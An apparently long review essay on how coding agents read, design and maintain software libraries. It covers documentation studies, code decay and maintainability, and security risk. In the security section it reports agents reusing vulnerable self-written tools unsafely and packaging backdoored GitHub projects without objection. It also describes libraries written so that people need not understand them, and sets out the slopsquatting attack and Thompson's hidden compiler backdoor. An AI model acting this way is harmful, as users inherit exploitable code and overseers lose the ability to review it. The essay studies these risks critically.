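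Their results don't support such a general conclusion. On DigitalRF, the ordinary README together with the function code was the best combination, at 88%. On Supervision, the paper reports in one place that only DeepSeek R1 did worse with the README, and in another that the README lowered accuracy in general. Many READMEs also introduce a project without explaining much about how to call it, and they would fail because of that missing information, whoever their intended reader is.

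The more useful finding is that a shorter file can work better. An early version of the file for Supervision included the complete code of many classes, and the two weakest models made things up. When signatures replaced the code, both succeeded every time. The shorter file also worked for all five models on another task, which was to blur the people in a picture and place an image over each one. Almost every attempt at that task without documentation had failed. DigitalRF's file was less successful, averaging 70% when the models couldn't search the web.

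Figures such as 64%, 88% and 96% suggest that each model made about five attempts, so small differences mean little. A larger problem is that these chatbots saw only what the researchers pasted in. An agent using clirs can already open the source code, so a file of signatures would save it some searching but give it no new information. The demonstration in *Readme_AI* (2025) has a similar limit. Llama 4 Maverick misdescribed Hedgehog, a C++ library for parallel computing, until it received a description from the library's owners. This shows that having information helps, but not whether one way of writing it works better than another.

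Agents may also find a library easier to use when they receive descriptions of its functions instead of the source code. Qwen3.7-plus, for example, reused far more of its own earlier functions when it received a list describing them than when it received their code.

### Examples that are too small

If agents copy examples, a poor example could be worse than none. *ADK Arena* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found some support for this while comparing 51 Python frameworks for building agents. In each run, a coding agent had five minutes to learn a framework and use it to write a small agent that could attempt a given benchmark. The study tested each framework on four benchmarks with two models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, for a total of 408 runs.

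They then restricted what the model could read. The share of attempts that produced an agent that ran and made real use of the framework was 40% with source code alone, 33% with neither source code nor documentation, and only 28% with documentation alone. The frameworks that still worked with neither tended to be popular ones, which were probably in the models' training data.

When models use little of a framework, Huang and colleagues blame the examples in its documentation. Many are minimal "quickstarts", and a model that copies one with few changes produces only a thin wrapper. For example, a quickstart might send one message to a language model and print the reply, when the benchmark needs an agent that calls tools repeatedly.

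This is plausible, but the researchers didn't test documentation with the examples removed. If the attempts were independent, the 5-point gap between documentation and no material could also be due to chance. The 12-point gap between source code and documentation is harder to attribute to chance, though it might reflect something else the source code provides, such as exact argument types.

The result seems to contradict the 96% success rate with examples in the Supervision experiment. Both results make sense if agents copy the nearest example whether or not it is adequate, since Supervision's examples probably covered most of what the task required and a quickstart usually doesn't. This is a reason to provide complete programs for a range of tasks, as Astra had to. A consumer could easily copy a clirs example that declares only a `-v` option, but would learn nothing from it about option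 groups.

Huang and colleagues also propose measuring how complex a framework is to use by the cost of writing an agent with it. The cost varied by a factor of 5.6, but a low cost didn't always mean an easy framework. Langroid had the lowest cost because the models gave up early, and it never produced a working agent. Haystack and AG2 cost more but worked on all four benchmarks with both models. A maintainer who recorded only token use could therefore mistake an abandoned attempt for an efficient one.

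### Interfaces that make up for a model's weaknesses

Research on interfaces for agents began with the commands that agents use to do their own work. In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 Turbo to fix 300 reported bugs in Python projects. It fixed 11.0% of them with an ordinary Linux shell and 18.0% with a small set of special commands for searching, viewing and editing files. The researchers then changed one feature of these commands at a time.

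| Change to the special commands | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|
| None | 18.0% |
| No edit command | 10.3% |
| Edit command accepts code with syntax errors | 15.0% |
| No search commands | 15.7% |
| Search shows one match at a time | 12.0% |
| Viewer shows 30 lines instead of 100 | 14.3% |
| Viewer shows the whole file | 12.7% |

With 300 bugs, differences of two or three points could easily be chance, but some effects are larger. Search is a good example of how a feature that is convenient for people may not suit an agent. Text editors often show one match at a time, and a person stops when they have seen enough. GPT-4 Turbo tended to go through every match, which used up its budget or filled its context, and it did worse than with no search commands at all. The successful version listed up to 50 matches, and if there were more, it showed none and suggested a narrower search. A similar warning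 might have helped GPT-5.6 Luna when it cut off the list of stemmers in tantivy and decided there weren't any.

The edit command discarded any change that introduced a syntax error and showed the agent the error. Catching errors early matters because agents recover poorly from them. An agent attempting an edit eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but after one failed edit its chance fell to 57.2%. Some of that drop will be because the edits that fail once tend to be the harder ones.

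A library can also detect mistakes early. For example, clirs could refuse to start if an option group names an option that doesn't exist, and list the options that do. Good error messages might matter less than expected, though. In the audit of 810 programs, Luna never classified a misleading error message as the main cause of failed tests or extra code. But the audit had no category for missing messages, and an error message might have prevented many of the failures that Luna attributed to incomplete explanations.

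Special commands can also become unnecessary as models improve. Some of the same researchers later released mini-SWE-agent, which, according to *SWE-MILE* (2026), gives the model only a general Bash shell. Most of the designers in LibraryDesignBench wrote entire libraries with it. Special commands are clearly less necessary than they were for GPT-4 Turbo, although without a comparison this doesn't prove that they would no longer help. If an interface compensates for one model's weaknesses, its maintainers may have to support it long after newer models have overcome them. This is a greater concern for a library than for a harness, because removing a library function breaks the programs that call it.

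### Instructions for the consumer

In LibraryDesignBench, instructing the consumer had a larger effect than instructing the designer. Luna scored 8.5 points higher with production libraries when it had the full instructions instead of the short prompt, while guiding Astra, the designer, raised scores by 2.3 points. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different libraries and consumers.

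A library's author doesn't usually write the consumer's prompt, but can put similar advice in the README or a skill. A project's owner can also put it in a repository instruction file such as AGENTS.md, which many coding agents read at the start of a session. For clirs, the advice might be to look for an existing option type before writing checks by hand. Advice in a file may work less well than advice in a prompt, because an agent may overlook the file or give it less weight than the user's request.

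Written advice doesn't always help. In the SkillsBench and Hugging Face experiments, its effect depended on who wrote the skill and which model used it. Advice may also do more to help agents find the right functions than to make their work correct, as it did with Luna. Duke University's Romero Lab reports a similar pattern on its protein design leaderboard, where agents have 17 tools through MCP. Guidance on the workflow brought the agents' choice of tools closer to an expert's, but they didn't evaluate their designs any more deeply.

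### One large call or several small parts?

Researchers disagree about how much a single function should do. Astra's guidance is to provide one call that carries out a whole task, and to accept small parts only if they make the consumer's program shorter. Yang and colleagues also recommended combining important operations into as few actions as possible. But Wang and colleagues want software to offer small, reusable capabilities that agents can combine, because nobody can predict every plan an agent will make. They acknowledge that very small capabilities would give agents more planning to do, and leave the right size as an open problem.

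Part of the disagreement comes from the difference between tools and libraries. An agent that calls a tool usually has to wait for the result before making the next call, so a job that needs five tools may take five steps. If each step had a 95% chance of going right and the agent couldn't recover from mistakes, all five would go right only 77% of the time. A single tool for the whole job avoids most of that risk. But an agent using a library can put five calls in one program, run it once and fix whatever fails. Combining operations helps less in a library, though it still makes programs shorter and means the agent has fewer functions to find.

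Small parts are also easier to justify in a library, because a library has to serve programs that its designer hasn't seen. If clirs exposed only the `parse` call shown earlier and kept the steps inside it private, it would suit most of `site-plan`. But a program that had to read a few options, load a settings file and then read the rest would need its own parser.

In the audit of 810 programs, 162 had extra code mainly because the library lacked a function that combined several common steps. Only 23 had extra code mainly because of the opposite fault, a function that bundled several steps when the consumer needed just one of them or a small variation. On these figures, designers should offer more functions that combine common steps.

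But the most common cause, in 215 programs, was a fixed choice that the consumer couldn't change. Large calls increase this risk because a function that does more has to make more decisions, and a consumer may abandon the function over any decision that has no setting. The danger may also be greater than the 23 cases indicate, because the designers in the audit had no guidance to prefer large calls. Libraries like the ones Astra wrote with that guidance might produce many more cases.

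The two approaches can be combined. A version of clirs could offer `parse` for the usual case, add optional settings for choices such as the width of the help text, and make the steps inside `parse` public. Pandas similarly lets a program load a spreadsheet in one call but also provides dozens of options and lower-level functions. The disadvantage is that the consumer has several ways to do the same thing. In the audit, having to choose between similar functions without guidance was the main cause of extra code in 33 programs and of failed tests in 29. Eleven programs in each group used Opus 5.5's libraries, the most for any designer, although those libraries had the highest score overall. A few lines in the README on when to use `parse` and when to use its parts would address this.

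LibraryDesignBench can't currently settle whether large calls or small parts are better. Its score favours large calls because it rewards short programs and ignores the size of the library, and the designers see some of the programs in advance. A fairer test would have the same designer write each library in three versions, with large calls only, with small parts only, and with both. Other agents would then use each version to write two groups of programs, one similar to the designer's samples and one with requirements the samples don't suggest. Large calls should do best on the first group. If they also did best on the second, the case for small parts would be much weaker.

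## What happens to agent-written code when later agents build on it?

Every consumer in LibraryDesignBench starts a new program with a finished library. But most programming involves changing existing code, and as agents write more of that code, later agents will inherit their choices. An awkward choice does little harm if nobody changes the program again, but it can create a lot of extra work if twenty later changes have to accommodate it.

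### Agents that extend their own code

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) had agents build programs whose requirements kept growing. Its 36 problems have three to eight stages each, for a total of 196 stages. One problem asks for a command-line program that searches source code, at first only in Python files. Later stages add JavaScript and C++, searches by code structure, automatic fixes, and finally Go, Rust and Java. An agent that ties its program closely to Python at the first stage will have to rewrite much of it at the second.

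The agent starts each stage in a fresh session with only the new requirements and the code from the previous stage. As in ProgramBench, hidden tests only run the finished program, so the agent chooses how to structure it. A stage counts as solved only if the program passes every test, including those from earlier stages.

None of the 15 models solved every stage of any problem. GPT-5.5 did best, solving 14.8% of the stages. It passed all the new tests at 28.1% of the stages, but at almost half of these, at least one older test failed. Some of these failures probably came from old mistakes the agent had never fixed, and others from features it had broken.

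The researchers measured two kinds of decay. Erosion is the extent to which a program's complexity sits in a few overgrown functions. Each function has a "mass", which is its cyclomatic complexity multiplied by the square root of its number of lines, and

erosion = mass of functions with complexity above 10 / mass of all functions.

Suppose a program has ten functions, each with a complexity of 4 and 25 lines. Each has a mass of 4 × √25 = 20, for a total of 200. An eleventh function with a complexity of 20 and 100 lines has a mass of 20 × √100 = 200. Only this function is above the complexity cut-off of 10, so the program's erosion is 200 / 400 = 0.5. The cut-off is somewhat arbitrary, since splitting the large function into three smaller ones could reduce erosion to zero without making the program much simpler. The other measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that duplicate other code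 or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code.

| Measure | Agents' programs | 473 open-source Python projects |
|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Share of histories in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |
| Typical rise in erosion per step | 0.026 | 0.005 |
| Typical rise in verbosity per step | 0.014 | 0.002 |

The growth rates are only roughly comparable because a step is a whole new feature for the agents but a sampled change for the open-source projects, many of which are so large that one change hardly affects the average. The researchers also chose the 137 patterns to detect waste typical of agents, which makes agents look worse on verbosity. But these patterns explain little of the growth, since matches with them barely became more frequent between the first and last stages, while duplicated code increased by 96%.

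Claude Opus 4.7's work on one problem shows how this happens. Its first version used argparse, Python's standard library for command-line options. Later it replaced argparse with a handwritten loop. For each of seven options, the loop repeated the same two branches, one for `--X val` and one for `--X=val`, though argparse already handles both forms. Over eight stages, the program's main function grew from 38 lines to 240.

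Instructions can make the code much cleaner. When the prompt listed wasteful habits to avoid, GPT-5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21 and its verbosity from 0.32 to 0.21, about the level of the open-source projects or better. The code generally still got worse from stage to stage, but it started out cleaner. But the share of stages GPT-5.5 solved fell from 14.8% to 9.2%. The 14.8% comes from its best run with the plain prompt, so the real drop may be smaller. Even so, there is no sign that the cleaner code made later stages easier.

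As the programs grew, the share of stages at which agents passed all the tests of explicitly described features fell from 64.6% at the start to 35.5% at the end, and the cost per stage more than doubled. But later stages may simply be harder. To find out how much the inherited code matters, researchers would have to give agents the same task with different existing code.

### The same task on human and agent code

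Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, made this comparison with tasks from four existing benchmarks, in which agents fix bugs or add features in real projects. For each task, they removed the bodies of the functions involved and had an agent rewrite them, which gave them one version of the project with the developers' functions and one with the agent's. They kept only cases where the agent's version passed the existing tests. The same model then attempted the original task on both versions.

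All four models could attempt 406 of the tasks on both the human and agent versions of the code. Weighting the paper's figures by task type gives an average success rate of 51.2% on human code and 45.8% on agent code. The average drop was 4.1 percentage points for bug fixes, 6.3 for new features and 8.2 for refactoring. Results were worse on agent code in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark, better in three and the same in one. The largest drop was 13.1 points, for GLM 4.7 on SWE-Bench Pro.

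Each model made only one attempt per version, so many of the individual gaps could be due to chance. The overall advantage of the human version is more certain. Of the 454 cases where a model succeeded on only one version, 64.3% were successes on the human version. Chance alone would very rarely produce such an uneven split, though the cases are not fully independent because several models attempted the same tasks.

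Patel and colleagues then looked for properties that predicted which version would succeed. The length and complexity of the inherited code made no detectable difference. The clearest warning sign in the agent's code was a change in how it checked inputs or handled errors. For example, the developers' function might raise an error when a setting is missing, while the agent's version returns an empty value. Where a judge model found such a change, the odds that only the human version led to success were 1.83 times as high. But the judge attributed only about a fifth of the failures it examined to such a change, so most of the gap remains unexplained.

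Part of the gap may come from two problems with the comparison that make agent code look less maintainable than it is. The tests for the follow-on task come from the same projects as the human code, so they may depend on how that code handles errors. An agent's version that behaves differently can fail them even if it is just as easy to extend. The projects are also public, so the models may have memorized the original functions during training.

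Still, undocumented behaviour matters in a library too. If one version of clirs stops with an error when a value is missing and the next returns an empty value, a program that relied on the error can break even though the function names and arguments are the same.

### Does messy code slow an agent down?

Programmers have long assumed that clean code is easier to change. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (Trivedi and Schmitt, 2026) tested whether this holds for agents, using two versions of each of six codebases. The versions behave the same, but SonarQube, a code quality checker, reports far more problems in one than in the other. Agents made each pair by either cleaning up a messy codebase or adding mess to a clean one. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 then attempted each of 33 tasks ten times on each version. Trivedi and Schmitt work for SonarSource, which makes SonarQube.

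In *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans*, Borg, Tornhill and colleagues (2026) asked models to refactor 5,000 short Python programs from programming contests and checked whether each program still passed its tests. They measured quality with CodeHealth, a score from 1 to 10 based on problems such as deep nesting. A program counts as healthy at 9 or above. Two of the researchers work for CodeScene, which sells a product that uses the score.

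| What the tests checked | Model or agent | Passed, cleaner code | Passed, messier code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program still works after refactoring | Gemma 3 27B | 55.7% | 40.6% |
| Same | Qwen3-Coder 30B | 80.7% | 72.2% |
| Same | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.8% | 84.0% |
| Same | Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 | 96.2% | 94.8% |
| Requested change works | Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 | 91.3% | 92.1% |

The experiments gave conflicting results on correctness. All five mid-sized models that Borg and colleagues tested broke healthy programs significantly less often than unhealthy ones, whereas Trivedi and Schmitt found no benefit. The most likely explanation is that stronger models cope better with messy code, because the differences for Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Code were also too small to rule out chance. Claude Code may have broken few programs partly because it changed little code, often just renaming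 variables.

The two experiments also looked for different failures. Borg and colleagues checked whether the program kept its existing behaviour, while Trivedi and Schmitt tested only the requested change, so they would have missed an agent that broke something else in the messier version. However, their matched pairs make it easier to tell whether code quality caused a difference in results. In the contest data, the unhealthy programs may solve harder problems, which would make them easier to break regardless of their quality.

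Claude Code used 7.1% fewer input tokens in the cleaner codebase and went back to files it had already edited 34% less often. The token difference is small given how much the runs varied. On six control tasks, which involved code that was the same in both versions, the agent used 3.8% more input tokens in the cleaner codebase, so differences of a few percent can arise by chance. Of the other 27 tasks, the agent used fewer tokens in the cleaner version on 16 and more on 11.

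Two tasks suggest that splitting up code during a clean-up helps an agent when it gives the agent a name to search for, and that otherwise it may only create more places to look. One codebase had functions of several hundred lines that handled many kinds of instruction. The cleaned version divided them into named helpers, so the agent could search for the right one, and it used 35% fewer input tokens. In another codebase, the clean-up added helpers around the main logic but left the logic unchanged, and input tokens rose by 8%.

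### What happened in projects that adopted an agent

Experiments with single tasks can't show what happens over months. In *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, He, Miller and colleagues (2025) studied 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. Most adopted it between August 2024 and March 2025. The researchers dated each adoption by the project's first Cursor settings file and compared adopters with similar projects that had no such file. They used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change in the adopters to remove trends that affect both groups.

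| Outcome | Average change after adoption | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added per month | +28.6% | Three to five times as many in the first month, no clear gain after two months |
| Number of changes committed | +2.6% (could be chance) | Brief rise at the start |
| Warnings from SonarQube | +30.3% | Throughout the six months shown |
| Cognitive complexity of the codebase | +41.6% | Throughout the six months shown |
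| Share of duplicated lines | +7.0% (could be chance) | No clear pattern |

The projects therefore gained speed briefly but kept the extra complexity. Much of that complexity came from having more code. In a second analysis that adjusted for codebase growth, Cursor raised complexity by about 9% and had no detectable effect on warnings.

He and colleagues also estimate that higher complexity slows later work, but this can't be the main reason the gain in speed disappeared, because they estimate that complexity would have had to roughly triple to cancel the gain. They think many developers lost interest in Cursor after the first weeks, which a settings file would not show. The tools and models in the study are also old now.

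In practice, the next to work on an agent's code is often a person. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) followed 854,139 lines that agents and people had added to 215 open-source projects. People made most of the later changes to the agents' lines. When an agent did make a change, it was almost always the one that had written the code. Lines from agents that work under a developer's supervision, mostly GitHub Copilot, tended to stay unchanged for longer than human lines. For Devin, which works more independently, the result depended on the method of analysis. People may leave code alone because it is good, because nobody uses it or because they are afraid to touch it, so long survival is ambiguous. If people do most of the upkeep, they may also repair some of the kind of decay that accumulates in SlopCodeBench.

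### How copied functions add up

Agents often write a function again even when they have seen an existing one, and later agents have to deal with every copy. Suppose a codebase starts with a single 30-line function, and twenty agents each add a feature that needs this function and 50 lines of other code. The codebase ends up with 1,030 lines if every agent calls the existing function, and 1,630 if every agent writes its own copy.

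The difference in reading is larger, because each agent has to read what all the earlier ones wrote. If every agent reads the whole codebase before starting, the twenty agents together read 10,100 lines with reuse and 15,800 with copying. In general, if each of n agents adds d unnecessary lines, the extra reading is

d × n(n − 1) / 2,

which is 30 × 190 = 5,700 lines here. Doubling the number of features roughly quadruples it. A bug in the function would also need fixing in 21 places instead of one.

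Real agents don't always copy. If they copied 30% of the time, close to the worst rate Ma, Wang and colleagues found when they gave agents series of tasks in one codebase, the total would be 11,810 lines, 17% more than with perfect reuse. Agents also search a large codebase instead of reading all of it, which further reduces the extra work from copying but makes it easier to miss one of the copies.

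Researchers have measured only some of the steps in this argument.

| Step | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Agents rewrite functions that already exist | Reuse experiments and logs of agents using libraries | Measured |
| Duplicates accumulate over successive changes | SlopCodeBench, but no clear rise in the Cursor projects | Measured in a benchmark, uncertain in practice |
| Later agents use more tokens as a result | Trivedi and Schmitt found a small effect of messy code in general | Partly measured, but not for duplicates alone |
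| Later agents fail more often as a result | Patel and colleagues found no link between failure and the length of inherited code | Inferred, with some evidence against it |
| The cost compounds over many changes | The arithmetic above | Inferred |

An experiment could fill the gap by giving agents two versions of a codebase that are identical except that one has a single shared function and the other has many copies of it. The task should require changing the function, because that is when an agent is most likely to update one copy and miss the others.

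### Keeping a library's users working

A library's maintainer has to consider the programs that use it. Renaming `Arg::count` in clirs might make the library tidier, but it would be a breaking change, because every program that uses the old name would stop compiling. The usual advice is to mark the old function as deprecated, offer a replacement, and remove the old one only in a later version. Many projects also follow semantic versioning, in which an increase in the first number of the version indicates breaking changes.

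Human maintainers don't set a very high standard here. *Breaking Changes in Software Ecosystems* (2026), a review of earlier research, reports that they rarely follow the whole process. They often delete public functions without warning, leave deprecated ones in place indefinitely, and choose version numbers that hide a breaking change.

*Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers* (Ferdous, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compares how often agents and people make potential breaking changes, such as deleting a function or changing an argument, in pull requests to open-source Python projects. The table gives the share of changed files in which the study's program found at least one such change.

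| Type of work | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| New features | 2.89% | 7.74% |
| Bug fixes | 2.69% | 5.32% |
| Performance improvements | 4.12% | 0.90% |
| Refactoring | 6.72% | 4.36% |
| Routine upkeep | 9.35% | 4.95% |
| All types | 3.45% | 7.40% |

Agents did better than people overall but worse at refactoring and routine upkeep, which make up much of a library maintainer's work. This may be because an agent reorganizing code can see and update every call within the project, but not the calls in other people's programs. However, agents and people did different tasks, so some of the difference may come from the kind of work developers give agents.

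The counts also don't measure how many users had a problem, because many of the projects are not libraries and a deleted function may have had no outside users. But the program examines the form of the code, so it would probably miss a function that keeps its arguments but starts returning an empty value instead of an error. Patel and colleagues found that such changes were the clearest warning sign in agents' code.

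LibraryDesignBench could support a more direct test. Each version of clirs already has 39 programs that consumers wrote with it, and tests for them. Researchers could ask an agent to add several features to clirs in sequence and rerun those tests after each change. If a program passed before a change and failed after it, the agent broke code that depends on the library. The agent should not see the 39 programs, because real maintainers seldom see most of the code that depends on their library and have to judge from its interface and documentation what users may rely on. EvolveTool-Bench's regression tasks are similar, but they cover only a short session with a small set of tools.

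## What are the risks when agents build the software they depend on?

A security flaw in clirs could go unnoticed for years, because every program that uses clirs would keep working until someone exploited the flaw. People usually notice sooner when a change breaks a program, because the program stops compiling or fails its tests. Agents that reuse one another's code can pass security flaws on, and can also bring in hostile code from outside. Over time, people may stop understanding software that only agents write and read, and the agents' own tools may come to depend on it. Researchers have measured how often agents write vulnerable tools and accept hostile code. The evidence about lost understanding and circular dependence is much thinner and consists mostly of argument.

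### Flaws that spread through reuse

A tool that is safe in the task an agent wrote it for can be dangerous when reused in another. Suppose a user asks an agent to unpack an archive, a single file that contains many others, and the agent writes a function to do it. The archive stores a path for each file. If a path begins with `../`, which means "the folder above", a function that doesn't check paths will write that file outside the chosen folder and may overwrite part of the system. The user's own archives are unlikely to contain such a path, but the agent may later use the function on an archive from a stranger, which might.

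In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) built 25 pairs of tasks like this, each based on a different known type of vulnerability. The agent could save a tool during the harmless first task and use it in the follow-up, where security mattered. Gemini 2.5 Pro then read the record of the follow-up and judged whether the agent had acted unsafely. If the agent had, Gemini also judged whether the saved tool was vulnerable or the agent had used a sound tool carelessly, for example by leaving out a check.

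| Model | Unsafe follow-up tasks | Because the tool was vulnerable | Because the agent used a sound tool unsafely |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76% | 48% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 68% | 28% | 40% |
| GPT-4o mini | 68% | 32% | 36% |
| Qwen3-235B | 68% | 48% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 68% | 28% | 40% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60% | 32% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 60% | 36% | 24% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56% | 24% | 32% |
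| Average | 65.5% | 34.5% | 31.0% |

The "over 76%" rate in the paper's introduction is for GPT-4o alone, which did worst of the eight models. Each model had only 25 cases, so one case changes its rate by 4 percentage points, and the differences between models mean little. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, by one case, but it also judged its own work.

A larger weakness is that Shao and colleagues report no comparison in which the agent wrote fresh code for the follow-up task. Models often write vulnerable code from scratch, so the 65.5% rate of unsafe behavior does not measure how much reuse added to the danger. The researchers also told the agent that it would earn a reward for creating helpful tools, and their instructions did not mention security.

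In almost half of the unsafe cases, the tool was sound, so inspecting it beforehand would not have revealed a problem. A separate demonstration in the paper shows how the setting can matter. A user asks an agent to remove personal identifiers from a customer database, and the agent writes a function that deletes a fixed list of them, such as names and phone numbers. Later the agent reuses the function on medical records, where it removes the names but leaves ages and postal codes that someone could use to identify patients.

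Tools that agents write for security purposes have flaws too. *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes EVOLVE, a system in which a model writes small Python functions, or "guardrail tools", that check whether another agent's planned action is risky. The system saves these functions and merges new ones into similar older ones. Its instructions list ten common types of security flaw to avoid, such as letting a user's text run as an operating system command. Even so, when DeepSeek and GPT-4o wrote the tools, more than 20% of new tools had such flaws on average. The share was 50% for the tools GPT-4o wrote for internet-connected devices.

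A model made those judgements, which would be weak evidence alone, but four security researchers also examined random samples of tools from three benchmarks without seeing the model's verdicts. They found flaws in 86 of 360 new tools (24%), and the model had found flaws in 89. The similar counts make the rate fairly credible for these models and these ten types of flaw. The flaws may not have been exploitable in a real system, and neither experiment measured actual damage.

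Reuse doesn't necessarily increase the average number of flawed programs, however. Suppose twenty programs need the same function, and an agent writes a flawed version 24% of the time. If agents write it separately for each program, an average of 4.8 programs will have the flaw, and there is a 99.6% chance that at least one will. If all twenty share one function, the average is still 4.8, but there is a 24% chance that every program has the flaw and a 76% chance that none does. With a shared function, reviewers also have one version to inspect instead of twenty, and one repair can fix every program.

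This is a good argument for sharing tools that someone inspects, but not for letting agents save whatever works. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) points out that tools an agent makes for itself have no outside audit trail, and that a dangerous tool can stay in the library indefinitely if it proves useful. A shared flaw is also more attractive to an attacker, who can use the same method against all twenty programs.

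### Hostile code and invented packages

An agent can also turn other people's code into a tool. Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in eight popular GitHub projects, producing 371 altered versions. They asked six models to package each version as an MCP tool and counted how often each model detected a problem and refused. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B each refused once. Qwen3-235B refused most often, in 27 cases (7.3%).

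These results partly reflect the instructions, which told the model to rely mainly on the project's README and to use the code only for reference. When the researchers told the models to assess the project's safety first and refuse if it was unsafe, Qwen3-235B refused 69.0% of the altered projects, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's refusal rate rose from 2.7% to 68.5%. Much of the problem was evidently that the models had not been asked to check for safety. Even with the safety instruction, Qwen3-235B accepted 115 projects containing malicious code. A model that refused every project would score 100%, so the improvement is also hard to judge without knowing how many clean projects the models would refuse under the same instruction.

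Most programs get their outside code from a registry, a public site such as PyPI for Python where anyone can publish a package. Attackers still published malicious packages there in 2026, which endangers human programmers as well as agents. Language models add another risk because they sometimes recommend packages that don't exist.

An invented package name does little harm by itself, since trying to install the package produces an error. *PackMonitor* (2026) explains that an attacker can collect the output of popular models, pick out invented names that come up often, and register packages under those names with malicious code inside. The next agent to invent the same name then installs the attacker's package without an error. According to *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026), Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation coined the word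 "slopsquatting" for this attack. The older practice of typosquatting relies on people mistyping a popular name.

The main study of the problem is *We Have a Package for You!* by Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025). They tested 16 models on about 40,000 programming questions, which produced more than a million package recommendations to check. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) gave the same prompts to newer models and found that the problem persists.

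Checking that a package exists before installing it may catch only half of the wrong names. *Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) used 300 prompts to test coding models that work on a user's own computer. Its detector looks up each package on PyPI, then uses a classifier to check the name and registry entry for suspicious features. The code contained no invented packages in 76% of runs. Half of the names the detector flagged were already on PyPI, as low-quality lookalikes of well-known projects.

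One of these names was `pil`. Python programs that edit images often contain the line `from PIL import Image`, but the maintained package that provides this code is Pillow. A model that guesses the package's name from the import line will get it wrong. Because `pil` is on the registry, an existence check would let it through, and so would a system that only prevents a model from writing unregistered names. But a lookalike isn't necessarily malicious, and a classifier may also reject legitimate packages that are new or obscure.

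The studies of invented names measure the opportunity for attackers, not how often they have succeeded. Agents may also be less exposed than one would expect from the rates, since only 1.3% of the pull requests in Twist and Zhang's sample added a new dependency. But that figure doesn't cover packages that an agent installs briefly while it works. Installing a malicious package once can be enough for an attack, because some packages run code as soon as they are installed. A company can avoid most of the danger by letting agents install only from an approved list, but someone has to maintain the list, and agents will find it even harder to adopt a useful new library.

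### Libraries that people need not understand

People can lose control of a library even without an attacker. Orlanski and colleagues told GPT-6 Astra, in extra guidance, that people didn't need to understand its libraries, and their benchmark would not take points off a library that no engineer could follow.

The effect on reviewers depends on which code they review. Someone reviewing `site-plan` would probably find a single call such as `parse("site-plan (--days DAYS | --forever)")` easier to read than a chain of builder calls. But clirs is harder to review because it has to interpret a small language of its own. Its reviewer has to find out what happens when the usage text is ambiguous, or when the value of `--days` starts with a dash. If the designer didn't write the rules down for people, the reviewer has to work them out from the code.

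A reviewer who can't do this can still run the tests, but will struggle to see which tests are missing or to tell a bug from a deliberate choice. Suppose clirs silently ignores the second of two conflicting options. An engineer who doesn't know what the designer intended can't say whether that is wrong, and can only check whether any program relies on it. If agents repeatedly fail to fix a fault, nobody else may be able to take over.

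A library written only for agents may have no one who understands its code. Few users of pandas know how it works inside, but they rely on the people who do to notice problems and repair them. An agent can explain unfamiliar code on request, which is useful, but a model that misunderstood a rule when it wrote the code may misunderstand it again when it explains the code.

All of this is conjecture, because nobody has measured how much reviewers lose. LibraryDesignBench would be a good place to start, since Astra wrote every library both with and without this guidance. Researchers could plant the same flaws in both versions, give engineers a fixed amount of time with each, and compare how many they find. If the engineers found as many flaws in one version as in the other, the wording of the instructions would matter less than it seems to.

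### When the tool helps to build its next version

In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, showed that reading a program's source code can't prove that the program is safe. His example was a compiler, which translates the source code that people read into the machine code that a computer runs. Programmers write the compiler for the language C in C itself, so they need an existing compiler to build each new one. Thompson explained how someone could use this circle to hide a backdoor:

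1. Change the compiler's source so that whenever it compiles the Unix login program, it adds code that accepts a secret password. Anyone who reads the compiler's source can still see the change.
2. Add another change, which makes the compiler recognize its own source and insert both changes when it compiles that.
3. Build the compiler once from this source, install it, and delete both changes from the source.

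The source code of the login program and the compiler is now clean, but the installed compiler adds the backdoor to every login program it builds and both changes to every new compiler. Thompson concluded that you can't fully trust code you didn't create entirely yourself.

A similar circle now exists around Bun, which runs programs written in JavaScript and which Anthropic bought in December 2025. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Bun's creator used Claude agents to translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust. Sumner confirms that Claude Code, the harness in which those agents worked, runs on Bun. In July 2026, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) searched his installed copy of Claude Code to check whether it used the new version. He found the names of 563 Rust source files and the label "Bun v1.4.0", although the latest public release was 1.3.14.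 Claude Code was therefore running on software that Claude agents had rewritten.

Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig in 1,448 files. Many of its bugs came from memory-management mistakes, such as using memory after releasing it, and Rust's compiler rejects most such mistakes. Sumner spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude and tried them on three files. He then ran about 50 automated workflows over 11 days, mostly with a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. At peak, 64 agents worked in parallel and wrote up to 1,300 lines a minute.

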